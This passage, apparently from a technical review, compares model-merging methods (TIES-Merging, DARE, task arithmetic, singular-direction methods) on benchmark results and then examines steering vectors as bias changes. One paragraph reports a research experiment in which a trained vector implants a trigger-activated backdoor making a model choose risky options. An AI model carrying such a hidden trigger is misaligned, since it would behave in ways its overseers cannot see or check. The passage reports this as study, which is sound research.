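TIES-Merging scored 66.4 on the eleven (IA)³ models, compared with 63.9 for task arithmetic. It scored higher in every comparison in this set, and Yadav and colleagues also found that it lost less performance than the alternatives as the number of tasks rose from two to seven. However, it closed only 7% to 23% of the gap between task arithmetic and the separate models, which was 10 to 20 points.

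To see which parts of the method earned the gain, they removed one at a time:

| Part removed | Points lost, T5-Base | Points lost, (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Sign election | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Disjoint mean (trimmed zeros count in the average) | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Scaling ($\lambda$ fixed at 1) | 2.5 | 5.2 |

Every step helped, but the two that control the size of the merged entries helped most. Sign election, which resolves conflicts, added little more than a point. On these figures, keeping zeroed entries out of the average seems to matter more than resolving sign conflicts.

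### DARE: dropping entries at random

If most of a task vector is redundant, perhaps it matters little which entries go. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, tested this with DARE, short for "drop and rescale". DARE sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability $p$ and divides the survivors by $1-p$:

$$\hat\tau_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ \tau_j / (1-p) & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

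The expected value of each entry is the original entry:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\tau_j] = p \cdot 0 + (1-p)\cdot\frac{\tau_j}{1-p} = \tau_j$$

With $p = 0.9$, for instance, an entry of 0.001 has a 90% chance of becoming zero and a 10% chance of becoming 0.01. Any single weight is then badly wrong. But a layer multiplies its weights by its inputs and adds up thousands of products. Each product is right on average, so many of the errors in the total cancel.

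The rescaling is essential. When Yu and colleagues dropped 90% of the entries in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and rescaled the rest, the activations at each layer kept a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those of the full fine-tuned model. Without rescaling, the similarity fell to about 0.68. Dropping 90% of the entries usually left test scores nearly unchanged, although a 70-billion-parameter instruction-following model got much worse. Larger models tended to tolerate more dropping. A 70-billion-parameter mathematics model still worked with 99% of its entries removed, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions failed.

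An unchanged expectation is not enough, as Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, point out, because in practice one drops the entries only once. What matters is how far a single draw can stray. Let $c_j = \Delta w_j x_j$ be the contribution of input $j$ to one output, meaning the change in the weight times the input. For $p$ above one half, their bound on the error $e$ in that output comes to

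$$|e| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p}{1-p}\,\log\frac{2}{\delta}\,\sum_j c_j^2}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Going from $p = 0.9$ to $p = 0.99$ multiplies the bound by 3.3. The error also grows with the size of the changes, which fits a failure that Yu and colleagues report. They took a coding model built on Code Llama, itself the product of much further training of Llama 2, and computed its task vector relative to Llama 2. Entries often exceeded 0.01, compared with less than 0.002 for most entries in ordinary fine-tuned models of that size. Dropping just 10% of them took the model's score on a coding test from 63.4% to zero.

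Deng and colleagues found that applying DARE at $p = 0.99$ to BERT, a small Google language model, cut its score on a test of grammatical judgement from 56.2 to 4.3. They brought the score back to 49.0 by multiplying the surviving changes by about 55 instead of 100, a factor they tuned on validation data. The smaller factor reduces noise but no longer preserves the expected value of the changes exactly. With a penalty on large changes during fine-tuning, the model scored 57.2 using the ordinary factor of 100.

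### Does random dropping reduce interference?

Yu and colleagues hypothesised that sparser task vectors would interfere with each other less often. At a drop rate of $p = 0.9$, two vectors both keep their entry at only 1% of coordinates, but DARE makes each surviving entry ten times as large. Under task arithmetic, which adds the vectors, the expected merged change at every coordinate is therefore the same as without DARE, including where opposite signs cancel. So to first order, DARE only adds noise and can't lower interference on average. Any gain has to come from the network's nonlinearity, a lucky random draw, or a nonlinear merging rule such as sign election.

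The results for a merge of three 13-billion-parameter models, one each for instructions, mathematics and code, are mixed. The scores are percentages on one test for each skill:

| | Instructions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned for the skill | 67.2 | 64.2 | 23.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 69.0 | 58.5 | 18.3 |
| Task arithmetic with DARE | 69.3 | 56.5 | 23.2 |
| TIES-Merging | 65.9 | 62.6 | 22.0 |
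| TIES-Merging with DARE | 72.5 | 58.0 | 29.3 |

DARE raised the code scores and lowered the mathematics scores. The code test has only 164 problems, so the improvement for task arithmetic means eight more problems solved. The code scores also make the merged models look better than they are, since the instruction model alone scored 36.6 on that test. In smaller BERT-type models, DARE changed the average results of five merging methods by between −0.03 and +0.84 percentage points.

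TIES-Merging gained more from DARE than task arithmetic did, partly because it started from a lower score. When Yu and colleagues merged only the instruction and mathematics models, task arithmetic scored 66.3 on mathematics and TIES-Merging scored 15.8. Adding DARE raised the TIES-Merging score to 36.2. They attribute the low initial score to trimming, which they say removes useful small entries. If DARE has already set most entries to zero, trimming removes those zeros first and so removes fewer useful entries. The scaling factor may also have contributed, because they tried only 0.5 and 1.0 for both methods, and the same factor has a different effect when task arithmetic sums entries than when TIES-Merging averages them.

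### What each method assumes

Trimming assumes that the weights fine-tuning changed most are the most important. This ignores the size of the input each weight multiplies, and the possibility that many small changes add up to something important. Yu and colleagues compared dropping changes at random with keeping only the largest ones. Random dropping did better in most cases, and its advantage grew with the drop rate. They attribute this to the combined contribution of the small changes. Rescaling can't fix the magnitude rule, because the changes that remain are already the largest. When they kept the largest changes and rescaled them at a drop rate of 70%, a mathematics score fell from 46.7 to 0.4.

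The opposite assumption, that no single entry matters much, holds only when the changes are small and numerous. Deng and colleagues found that choosing entries by importance can beat random dropping when the changes are large and nobody can redo the fine-tuning. Song and Zheng list several later methods that fall between random dropping and selection by importance, including DELLA, which samples entries at random but accounts for their magnitude, and CABS, which accounts for conflicts between vectors when choosing what to keep and balances the tasks' contributions.

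Sign election assumes that the sign with more total magnitude is right, but magnitude depends on the training recipe as well as the task. Song and Zheng note that differences in learning rate, amount of data or length of training can let one model's changes dominate a merge. A model trained with larger steps would determine the sign more often, whether or not its task needed those weights more. Rescaling the vectors to equal length beforehand would remove the advantage of a longer vector, but not differences in how each vector's length is spread over its entries.

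### Merging at larger scale

Most of these experiments used fairly small models or merged only two or three large ones. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) ran 384 merges of Google's PaLM-2 models, which ranged from 1 to 64 billion parameters. Prateek Yadav also led the TIES work. The team fully fine-tuned specialists for eight kinds of task, such as summarisation and sentiment analysis, and merged two, four, six or eight of them, with three random selections for each setting. Half of the specialists started from the plain pre-trained model and half from a version that had already had *instruction tuning*, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions.

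These are the results for merging all eight specialists, as a share of each specialist's own performance. "DARE-TIES" drops entries at random before electing signs.

| Starting model | Average | Task arithmetic | DARE-TIES | TIES-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, 1 billion | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Pre-trained, 8 billion | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Pre-trained, 24 billion | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
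| Pre-trained, 64 billion | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Instruction-tuned, 1 billion | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Instruction-tuned, 8 billion | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Instruction-tuned, 24 billion | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Instruction-tuned, 64 billion | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The starting model mattered far more than the merging method. At 8 billion parameters, instruction tuning raised the share of performance that task arithmetic kept from 0.42 to 0.88. Yadav, Vu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning further disentangles the weights, in Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' sense of the word, but did not measure this.

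For the largest instruction-tuned models, the choice of method hardly mattered. The study attributes this to their having far more parameters than the limited fine-tuning data requires, which makes the details of resolving interference less important. That would explain a tie, but not the results with pre-trained models, where interference was severe and TIES-Merging should have had the most interference to resolve. Across all 32 combinations of starting model, size and number of specialists, TIES-Merging matched task arithmetic on the specialists' own tasks in five and did worse in the other 27.

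On tasks that none of the specialists had trained for, TIES-Merging did slightly better than the other methods in some settings. But when it merged eight specialists from the 64-billion-parameter pre-trained model, it improved on the starting model by 15%, compared with 35% for task arithmetic. With eight specialists from the instruction-tuned model of the same size, all four methods improved on the starting model by 9% or 10%, compared with 5% for training one model on all eight kinds of task together.

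## Do later tests confirm that sign conflicts are the problem?

TIES-Merging did no better than task arithmetic in the PaLM-2 merges, even where interference was severe. Sign conflicts may do less harm than one would expect from how many there are. Whether a count of conflicts is high depends on how many would be expected between two unrelated vectors.

### How many conflicts to expect

Suppose that two vectors have cosine similarity $c$ and that their entries follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. At each coordinate, the two entries then behave like the projections of one random point in a plane onto two lines that meet at an angle of $\arccos c$. Their signs differ when the point falls into one of two opposite wedges, which together cover a share $\arccos(c)/\pi$ of the plane. The share of coordinates where the signs agree is therefore

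$$1 - \frac{\arccos c}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin c}{\pi}$$

Orthogonal vectors have $c = 0$, so they conflict at half of all coordinates. A cosine of 0.1 lowers the expected share of conflicts only to 46.8%, and a cosine of 0.45 lowers it to 35.1%. If the entries are roughly Gaussian, a raw count of conflicts therefore adds no information beyond the cosine unless it differs from what the formula predicts.

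A sign conflict can also be harmless. Take $u = (2, 1)$ and $v = (1, -2)$, which are orthogonal and conflict at the second coordinate. Their sum is $(3, -1)$. Suppose each task's benefit from a merged change is proportional to the dot product of that change with the task's own vector. For $u$, the dot product is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1 = 5$ with $u$ alone and $3 \cdot 2 - 1 \cdot 1 = 5$ with the sum. The same holds for $v$, so both tasks keep their full benefit. Sign election with the disjoint mean instead gives $(1.5, -2)$, which lowers the dot product for $u$ from 5 to 1 and raises the one for $v$ only from 5 to 5.5.

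In long vectors, each task wins and loses the sign election at about the same number of coordinates, but the election still makes the merged vector less similar to each task's vector. For two independent Gaussian vectors of equal length, the plain sum has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Sign election and the disjoint mean, without trimming, lower this to 0.59. This arithmetic shows that vectors can conflict in sign at half their coordinates without interfering at all, but it can't show that sign election hurts in practice, because real networks are not linear.

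### Counts in trained models

Khan, Navin Kumar R and Akhil P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, compared real counts with the formula. Their model, Laya, has 421 million parameters and answers a multiple-choice question in one pass, without writing text. Starting from the same released weights, they trained a plain version and several specialists. The four specialists that matter here were each trained on one extra kind of example: options with rewritten names, requests to a personnel department, texts with planted instructions to choose a wrong answer, or texts padded with filler. In this comparison, each task vector is the specialist's weights minus the plain version's weights, not minus the released weights.

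On average, two specialists' vectors had the same sign at 66.5% of the coordinates that both had changed. This is close to the 65.0% average obtained by applying the formula to each pair, whose cosines averaged 0.45. The sign agreement therefore adds little evidence of cooperation between the tasks beyond what the cosines already show.

The cosine comes largely from how the vectors were built. Subtracting one plain model from two others puts the random part of that model's training into both differences. If three models had moved equal distances in independent directions, the two differences would have a cosine of 0.5. Khan and colleagues found 0.50 for two more plain models that differed from the first only in their random seeds.

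Among coordinates in the largest fifth of both vectors, the signs agreed 88.4% of the time, which leaves about 12% for TIES-Merging to resolve. Large entries should agree more often than small ones, and if the vectors were Gaussian with a cosine of 0.45, about 96% of these signs should agree. The shortfall may reflect real conflicts among the large entries, or it may only mean that weight changes don't follow a single Gaussian distribution.

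The formula also fits a pair of nearly orthogonal vectors. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) compares two LoRA specialists trained from the language model Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model carries out tasks in simulated apps. One trained on the easiest tasks and the other on tasks one level harder. They changed many of the same coordinates, with an overlap of about 65%, because LoRA adapted the same matrices in both. Their cosine was only 0.06 to 0.10, depending on the stage of training. The signs agreed at 51.9% of the shared coordinates, which is what the formula gives for a cosine of 0.06.

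### Does removing the conflicts help?

Khan and colleagues merged their four specialists in several ways. For each merged model they measured the average share of the specialists' improvements that it kept. They also counted how many of 1,065 general test answers differed from the plain model's. The brackets give 95% intervals, and the rows run from the gentlest merge to the most drastic:

| Merge | Answers changed (%) | Improvement kept (%) | General accuracy (points) |
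|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming alone | 5.2 | 31 [21, 44] | +0.5 |
| TIES-Merging, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 5.5 | 36 [26, 49] | +1.1 |
| Plain average | 8.8 | 52 [38, 64] | +1.7 |
| Sign election alone | 10.4 | 59 [44, 72] | +1.9 |
| TIES-Merging, $\lambda = 1$ | 11.0 | 64 [50, 76] | +1.5 |
| TIES-Merging, $\lambda = 1.5$ | 13.4 | 76 [63, 89] | +1.1 |
| Plain sum at half strength | 13.4 | 75 [62, 88] | +1.1 |
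| Plain sum at full strength | 24.1 | 42 [3, 63] | −9.0 |

At its usual setting of $\lambda = 1$, TIES-Merging kept more than either the average or the full sum. The table suggests that most of this is a matter of size. Whatever the method, the improvement kept rises with the number of changed answers, until the full sum overshoots. The half-strength sum, which leaves every sign conflict in place, did as well as the best version of TIES-Merging. (Khan and colleagues picked both of those settings on the test items, so both figures are somewhat optimistic.)

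The results for trimming alone and sign election alone fit the same pattern. Sign election kept 28 points more than trimming, but it also changed twice as many answers, so the gap is weak evidence that signs matter more than small entries.

These results come from one small model, with synthetic training data and only four skills. They also vary widely by chance, since replacing one specialist with another training run of it changed the result by up to 8 points for the average and 23 for the full sum. Training one model on all the data kept 120% and 116% of the improvements in two runs, far more than any merge. These figures can exceed 100% because that model saw every specialist's extra examples.

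McClendon compared TIES-Merging with RAM+, a method that averages the entries both specialists changed and enlarges those that only one changed, regardless of sign. Out of 168 test tasks, TIES-Merging completed 24, RAM+ 26 and a jointly trained model 27, differences well within chance. The average share of checks passed per task, a finer score, distinguished the joint model (0.54) from both merges (0.45 and 0.46), but not the merges from each other. McClendon explains that both methods come close to plain averaging when vectors are nearly orthogonal. That fits RAM+ better than TIES-Merging, which discards the smaller entry wherever signs conflict. The experiment also had no plain-average baseline, and each model came from a single training run.

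Most of these tests merge specialist models that one team trained for the purpose. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) instead used public fine-tuned checkpoints, twelve for each of four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The study merged random subsets of each model's checkpoints with six methods and scored the results on sixteen benchmarks. It tested whether merging improves the model in general, not whether the merged model keeps each specialist's skill.

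Only task arithmetic gave reliable gains, and they were small. Merging all twelve checkpoints with it raised average accuracy by 1.0 point, compared with 0.1 for both TIES-Merging and Model Stock. Model Stock moves only part of the way from the original model to the checkpoints' average, and it moves less when the checkpoints disagree more. Every task-arithmetic merge of six or more checkpoints beat the original model, although only a quarter of the individual checkpoints did.

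"Task arithmetic" here means a plain average, because Hitit and colleagues' software divided the sum by the number of checkpoints. The checkpoints' task vectors were largely orthogonal, and the average of twelve orthogonal vectors of equal length is 29% as long as each one. The merged model therefore stayed close to the original model. Without the division, accuracy fell quickly as $\lambda$ rose.

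Hitit and colleagues argue that other methods failed because their merges moved too far from the original model, and the merges that moved furthest lost the most. This explanation fits two of the direction-based methods described below well, but it doesn't explain why TIES-Merging gained less than averaging, since both stayed close to the original. Hitit and colleagues had to set $\lambda$ to 0.1 to keep TIES-Merging close, and its accuracy fell steadily at higher values.

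They offer a separate hypothesis for TIES-Merging. In a plain average, the accidental changes from many fine-tunings have random signs and cancel out. Trimming removes small entries that contribute to this cancellation, and sign election removes entries that disagree with the elected sign, so large accidental changes survive. If this is right, some sign conflicts are useful because they let an average remove noise. The hypothesis fits the measured lengths of the merged vectors, but nobody has tested it directly.

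### Overlapping directions

A rival diagnosis starts from the fact that a layer's weights form a matrix, whose individual entries mean little by themselves. Singular value decomposition writes the change that fine-tuning makes to such a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part takes the amount of direction $v_i$ in the layer's input, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and adds that much of direction $u_i$ to the output. On this view, two tasks interfere when their changes respond to the same input directions or write to the same output directions. Counting sign conflicts would not detect this overlap, because it treats the matrix as a flat list of numbers.

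Several merging methods build on the idea. KnOTS, meant for LoRAs, expresses all the updates in a shared set of directions before applying a method such as TIES-Merging. Task Singular Vectors, or TSV-M, keeps the strongest $1/T$ of each task's directions, where $T$ is the number of tasks, and then replaces the combined set with the nearest orthogonal set. Iso-C adds the task vectors and then sets every singular value of the sum to their mean, so that no direction dominates. A variant, Iso-CTS, also includes directions specific to single tasks.

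Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, in *DC-Merge*, add a method of their own. They even out the singular values within each task vector, convert all the vectors to a shared orthogonal basis, merge them there and convert the result back. Their comparison used the smallest CLIP image model. The figures are normalised accuracies in percent:

| | Full fine-tuning, 8 tasks | Full fine-tuning, 20 tasks | LoRA, 8 tasks | LoRA, 16 tasks |
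|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 76.6 | 66.8 | 61.7 | 68.9 |
| TIES-Merging | 81.1 | 69.9 | 62.1 | 70.1 |
| KnOTS with TIES-Merging | – | – | 65.0 | 70.8 |
| TSV-M | 92.3 | 84.3 | 68.3 | 72.7 |
| Iso-CTS | 91.8 | 85.5 | 72.7 | 74.0 |
| DC-Merge | 93.6 | 88.2 | 73.9 | 75.8 |

With full fine-tuning, TIES-Merging gained three to five points over task arithmetic, and the methods based on directions gained 15 to 21.

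Zhang and colleagues also checked whether sign election still helps after the updates are put in a shared basis and their singular values are evened out. On eight LoRA tasks, task arithmetic then scored 73.8 and TIES-Merging scored 73.9. With 12 and 16 tasks, the difference was again less than 0.1. Handling directions first therefore left almost no harm from sign conflicts for election to repair.

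Overlap between tasks is only part of the explanation. Evening out the singular values within each task vector, which leaves its directions unchanged, raised task arithmetic from 61.7 to 69.1 by itself. Merging in the shared basis alone raised it to 68.1. So much of the gain comes from strengthening each task's weaker directions, not from separating the tasks.

The large gains on image models did not recur on Hitit and colleagues' public language models. With twelve checkpoints, TSV-M lowered average accuracy by 2.4 points and Iso-C lowered it by 5.4. Both moved the weights at least 100 from the original, and often over 300 in the 8-billion-parameter models, compared with less than 50 for most other methods. Hitit and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ for both, so a smaller scale might have reduced accuracy less. Their third direction-based method, Subspace Boosting, raises the weak singular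 values of a merge. Combined with task arithmetic, it gained 1.1 points with twelve checkpoints but lost 4.5 on average with two.

Liu, Li and Zhou (2026), in *GLOBA*, tried to show which kinds of overlap do the damage. They expressed the changes from two fine-tuned Llama 2 models in a common set of input and output directions and dropped the weakest entries. Then they added parts of one model's change to the other model. These are scores on a mathematics test when they added parts of a code model or an instruction-following model to a mathematics model:

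| Part added | From the code model (%) | From the instruction model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 49.2 |
| Inputs and outputs both orthogonal | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| Same entry, same sign | 5.4 | 52.0 |
| Same entry, opposite sign | 0 | 44.4 |
| All parts | 43.1 | 45.6 |

The orthogonal part was harmless, as Liu and colleagues expected. The effect of overlap depended on the pair of tasks. With the instruction model, only opposite signs did damage, which is what the sign-conflict account predicts. With the code model, same-sign overlap was nearly as destructive as opposite-sign overlap. In a third pair, code and instructions, both kinds of overlap raised the code score. ("Sign" here refers to entries in the common directions, not to single weights.)

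The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with any method that sorts entries into good and bad. Adding everything from the code model left a score of 43.1%, but adding either overlapping part alone nearly destroyed the mathematics skill. The parts evidently compensate for each other, so deleting the ones that look harmful can make the result worse. For mathematics and instructions, Liu and colleagues ended up multiplying the opposite-sign entries by 1.2 and the rest by 0.7. Compared with deleting the opposite-sign entries, this raised the instruction score from 30.3 to 39.1 but lowered the mathematics score from 52.2 to 50.0.

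They also offer a proof that orthogonal parts cannot conflict, but it only rules out cancellation in one layer's output. If two changes have orthogonal input and output directions, their contributions to that output are orthogonal and can't cancel. But an input from the second task may still contain some of the first task's input directions, and then the first change alters the second task's output. Ruling that out also requires a condition on the inputs, like the one from Iurada and colleagues.

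### Clashing representations

Another diagnosis is based on activations rather than weights. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, observed that merging greatly reduces accuracy on some tasks almost regardless of the method. They fine-tuned several language models separately on eight standard language tasks, then merged each model's eight versions using five methods. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, every method reduced accuracy on WNLI, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, by between 45% and 79% relative to the version fine-tuned on that task. On classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the loss was less than 2% with four of the methods and 100% with DARE.

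Across the whole experiment, the task had a highly significant effect on the loss and the merging method did not. Some collapses involve more than a loss of skill. WNLI has only two answers, and the averaged 14-billion-parameter model was right 12.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It may have learned to answer in the wrong form, or picked up a rule from another task that reverses the right answer.

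To find out what predicts a collapse, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of the eight 3-billion-parameter checkpoints. They computed four measures of conflict from the weights and one from the activations. For the last, they ran both models of a pair on the same inputs, five from each task, and measured the distance between their final-layer activations. These are the p-values for the correlation between each measure and the loss, where a value below 0.05 counts as significant:

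| Measure | Four methods other than DARE | DARE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of coordinates with different signs | 0.38–0.66 | 0.88 |
| Size of the differences at those coordinates | 0.16–0.24 | 0.98 |
| Size of the differences at all coordinates | 0.09–0.19 | 0.83 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.26–0.46 | 0.64 |
| Distance between activations | 0.001–0.006 | 0.15 |

Cao and colleagues report only p-values. With 28 pairs, those p-values correspond to correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 for the distance between activations (excluding DARE) and less than 0.2 for the share of sign conflicts. The 28 pairs come from only eight checkpoints, so they are not independent, and a test this small would miss a weak effect of sign conflicts. Still, the share of sign conflicts was among the worst predictors, and the cosine did little better.

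The measure can also help choose which tasks to merge. In a group of eight LoRAs, one task lost 70.8% of its performance under TIES-Merging. Cao and colleagues replaced that task with tasks whose activations were closer to those of the rest of the group, and the worst loss fell to 17.8% in one new group and 19.1% in another.

It is less clear whether clashing activations *cause* the collapse. Final-layer activations are one step from the output, so a large distance there may just mean that the two models give very different answers to the same input. The distance could result from conflicts among the weights that simple counts miss.

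The theory that Cao and colleagues offer does not settle this. Let $\Delta$ be the largest distance between any two specialists' activations, as a root mean square over inputs. Whatever the merged model's activations are, they must be at least $\Delta/2$ away from those of one of the two, so the worst squared error is at least $\Delta^2/4$. The theorem also shows that some weighted average of the models keeps it down to

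$$\frac{d}{2(d+1)}\,\Delta^2$$

where $d$ is the number of activation dimensions. (The introduction to the paper presents this larger figure as a minimum, but the theorem shows only that it is achievable.) The proof assumes that every weighted average of the specialists has a low training loss. That is an odd assumption for explaining a collapse, since a merged model with a low loss has not collapsed.

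### Where sign election does help

TIES-Merging is still useful. It beat task arithmetic by between 0.1 and 4.3 points of accuracy in all nine of Zhang and colleagues' settings with fully fine-tuned image models, although the direction-based methods did far better. It is also safer than a full-strength sum when nobody can tune $\lambda$. In Khan and colleagues' tests, the full sum lost nine points of general accuracy. TIES-Merging at $\lambda = 1$ and a plain average both avoided that loss, and TIES-Merging kept somewhat more of the specialists' improvements than the average did.

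The large gain that Yadav and colleagues got from jointly trained signs also stands, so the choice of sign can matter a great deal. The later tests cast doubt on whether a vote weighted by magnitude finds the right signs, and on whether the number of conflicts is a good indicator of the damage.

With language models, the results depend on which pair is merged. When Liu and colleagues merged 13-billion-parameter mathematics and code models, TIES-Merging scored higher than task arithmetic on both mathematics (60.0% against 58.9%) and code (15.6% against 8.8%). With the 7-billion-parameter models for the same skills, it raised the code score from 15.0% to 22.4% but lowered the mathematics score from 51.3% to 4.3%.

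## Is adding a steering vector a kind of weight change?

The evidence on interference so far comes from changes to weights. It would apply most directly to steering if adding a steering vector were also a weight change, which it is in one exact sense.

### Steering as a change of bias

A linear layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$ and adds a fixed vector $b$, the bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out that adding a steering vector $v$ right after such a layer, at strength $m$, is the same as changing the bias:

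$$(Wh + b) + mv = Wh + (b + mv)$$

Adding a steering vector usually has exactly the same effect as changing a bias, whatever the vector's strength. Each layer of a transformer ends with a matrix whose output goes into the residual stream, so adding the vector to that matrix's bias also adds it to the stream. The steered model then runs as an ordinary model with slightly different weights.

Adding a steering vector is equivalent to changing a bias only if the vector is added at every token, because a bias acts at every token. Panickssery and colleagues steered only the tokens after the user's prompt, so their method is not a bias change. Many language models have no biases in these layers, so $b$ starts at zero and the change adds a new parameter. Some models, such as Gemma 3, also rescale a layer's output before adding it to the stream, so a bias placed before the rescaling has a different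 effect from a vector added after it.

For two vectors at the same layer, the new bias is $b + m_1v_1 + m_2v_2$. Parts of the vectors that point in opposite directions cancel in this sum, but any other interference must arise in later layers.

A general weight change instead adds a shift that depends on the input, since $(W + \Delta W)h = Wh + \Delta W h$. Take the steering vector $v = (1, 2)$ at strength 1 and the weight change

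$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Input $h$ | Shift from steering | Shift from the weight change |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 4) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, 0) |

Steering shifts both inputs by the same amount, while the weight change shifts one of them twice as far and the other not at all. The weight change would shift a third input, (1, 3), in the opposite direction, by (−2, −4). This $\Delta W$ has rank one, like the smallest possible LoRA, so all its shifts lie along one line and differ only in length and sign.

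Any such weight change contains a steering vector. If $\bar h$ is the average input, then

$$\Delta W h = \Delta W \bar h + \Delta W (h - \bar h)$$

The term $\Delta W \bar h$ is the same for every input, and the rest averages to zero. In the example, the two inputs in the table average to (2, 1), and $\Delta W \bar h$ is (1, 2), which equals $v$. A fixed vector can reproduce this average shift but not the variation around it. Only experiments can show how much the variation matters.

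### How much of fine-tuning a fixed vector can replace

Sometimes it matters little. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained LoRAs on tasks where a model learns something its training texts only imply. For example, a model trained to choose risky options that are never labelled risky may later describe itself as a risk-taker. They found that a LoRA on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B was often enough for the model to learn this way.

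They then recorded the shift that the LoRA added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of shifts had a cosine similarity with an absolute value close to 1, so the shifts lay on roughly one line, as in the example above. They could still differ in sign or length, which an absolute cosine ignores. Wang and colleagues averaged the shifts into an ordinary steering vector, which reproduced part of the LoRA's effect, but less reliably than the LoRA itself.

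Vectors they trained from scratch did better, matching or beating the LoRAs on every test except those with a *backdoor*, a trigger in the prompt that switches a behaviour on. (In two tasks they added the vector only at the tokens of a code name, so those vectors were not biases.) Repeated training runs for the same task produced vectors with low cosine similarity. Quite different directions can therefore have much the same effect, so a low cosine similarity between two steering vectors is weak evidence that they do different things.

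In the backdoor experiment, a model had to choose risky options only when the trigger was present. Surprisingly, one fixed vector, always added at the last token, achieved this almost perfectly on new examples of the kind it was trained on. Later layers can thus turn a constant shift into behaviour that depends on the input. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector changes which earlier tokens the last token attends to, and they have some preliminary evidence. Neither the vector nor the LoRA passed the harder test of whether the model could report having a backdoor.

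Mathematical reasoning is a harder test. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, added one trainable vector after every layer and trained only those vectors, by reinforcement learning. These are the scores after training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and testing on new problems from it:

| | Qwen2.5 1.5B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (%) |
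|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.6 | 29.3 | 1.1 | 66.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 78.9 | 86.5 | 76.5 | 87.2 |
| Fixed vectors | 73.8 | 79.9 | 70.4 | 87.2 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 74.2 | 85.4 |

The fixed vectors produced most of the improvement. Some of it probably came from learning the answer format, since a solution counted only if the model put its answer in a box, and a score near zero suggests that the original models rarely did. In the three models without instruction tuning, the vectors fell 5 to 7 points short of full fine-tuning, and LoRA closed more than half of that gap. Sinii and colleagues attribute this to LoRA's finer control over what it adds to the stream. LoRA also trains more parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of making the addition depend on the input.

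The later *Label-free steering* (2026) also trains only about 100,000 bias parameters, rewarding the model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers.

All these vectors come from training. Their success shows only that a good direction exists, not that averaging activations will find it.

### Comparing the two inside a layer

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, asked where in a layer one should steer to imitate fine-tuning. A transformer layer, which they call a block, has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. In most current language models the MLP is *gated*:

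$$\text{GLU}(h) = W_d\,\big(\phi(W_g h) \odot W_u h\big)$$

The matrices $W_g$ and $W_u$ map the input to a wider inner layer, $\phi$ is a nonlinear function, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $W_d$ maps the result back to the width of the stream. Write $a_g = W_g h$, $a_u = W_u h$ and $z = \phi(a_g) \odot a_u$. To first order, a small shift $\Delta h$ before the MLP changes its output by

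$$W_d\big[\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u \odot (W_g\,\Delta h) + \phi(a_g) \odot (W_u\,\Delta h)\big]$$

Small changes to the three matrices instead change the output by

$$\Delta W_d\, z + W_d\big[\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u \odot (\Delta W_g\, h) + \phi(a_g) \odot (\Delta W_u\, h)\big]$$

The bracketed terms have the same form, but the steering formula has no counterpart to $\Delta W_d\, z$, the effect of changing the last matrix. A shift added after the MLP can supply this missing term directly.

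Adila and colleagues describe this term as the only difference, which slightly overstates the similarity. For the brackets to match term by term, a single $\Delta h$ would have to satisfy both $W_g\,\Delta h = \Delta W_g\,h$ and $W_u\,\Delta h = \Delta W_u\,h$. If the inner layer is four times as wide as the stream, there are eight equations for every unknown. The required $\Delta h$ would also change with $h$. The two updates therefore have a similar form but are not equal in general, even to first order.

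They go further and steer after the whole block, where the MLP's output has rejoined the residual stream. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output was only 40% to 70% as large as the block's, so a method that reads only the MLP's output misses much of what attention and earlier layers contribute. The choice of location matters only when the shift depends on what the steering method can read, since adding a fixed vector gives the same total just before or just after the two streams join.

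Theirs does. Adila and colleagues call the method steering, but at every layer they train a small network:

$$h \;\to\; h + W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$$

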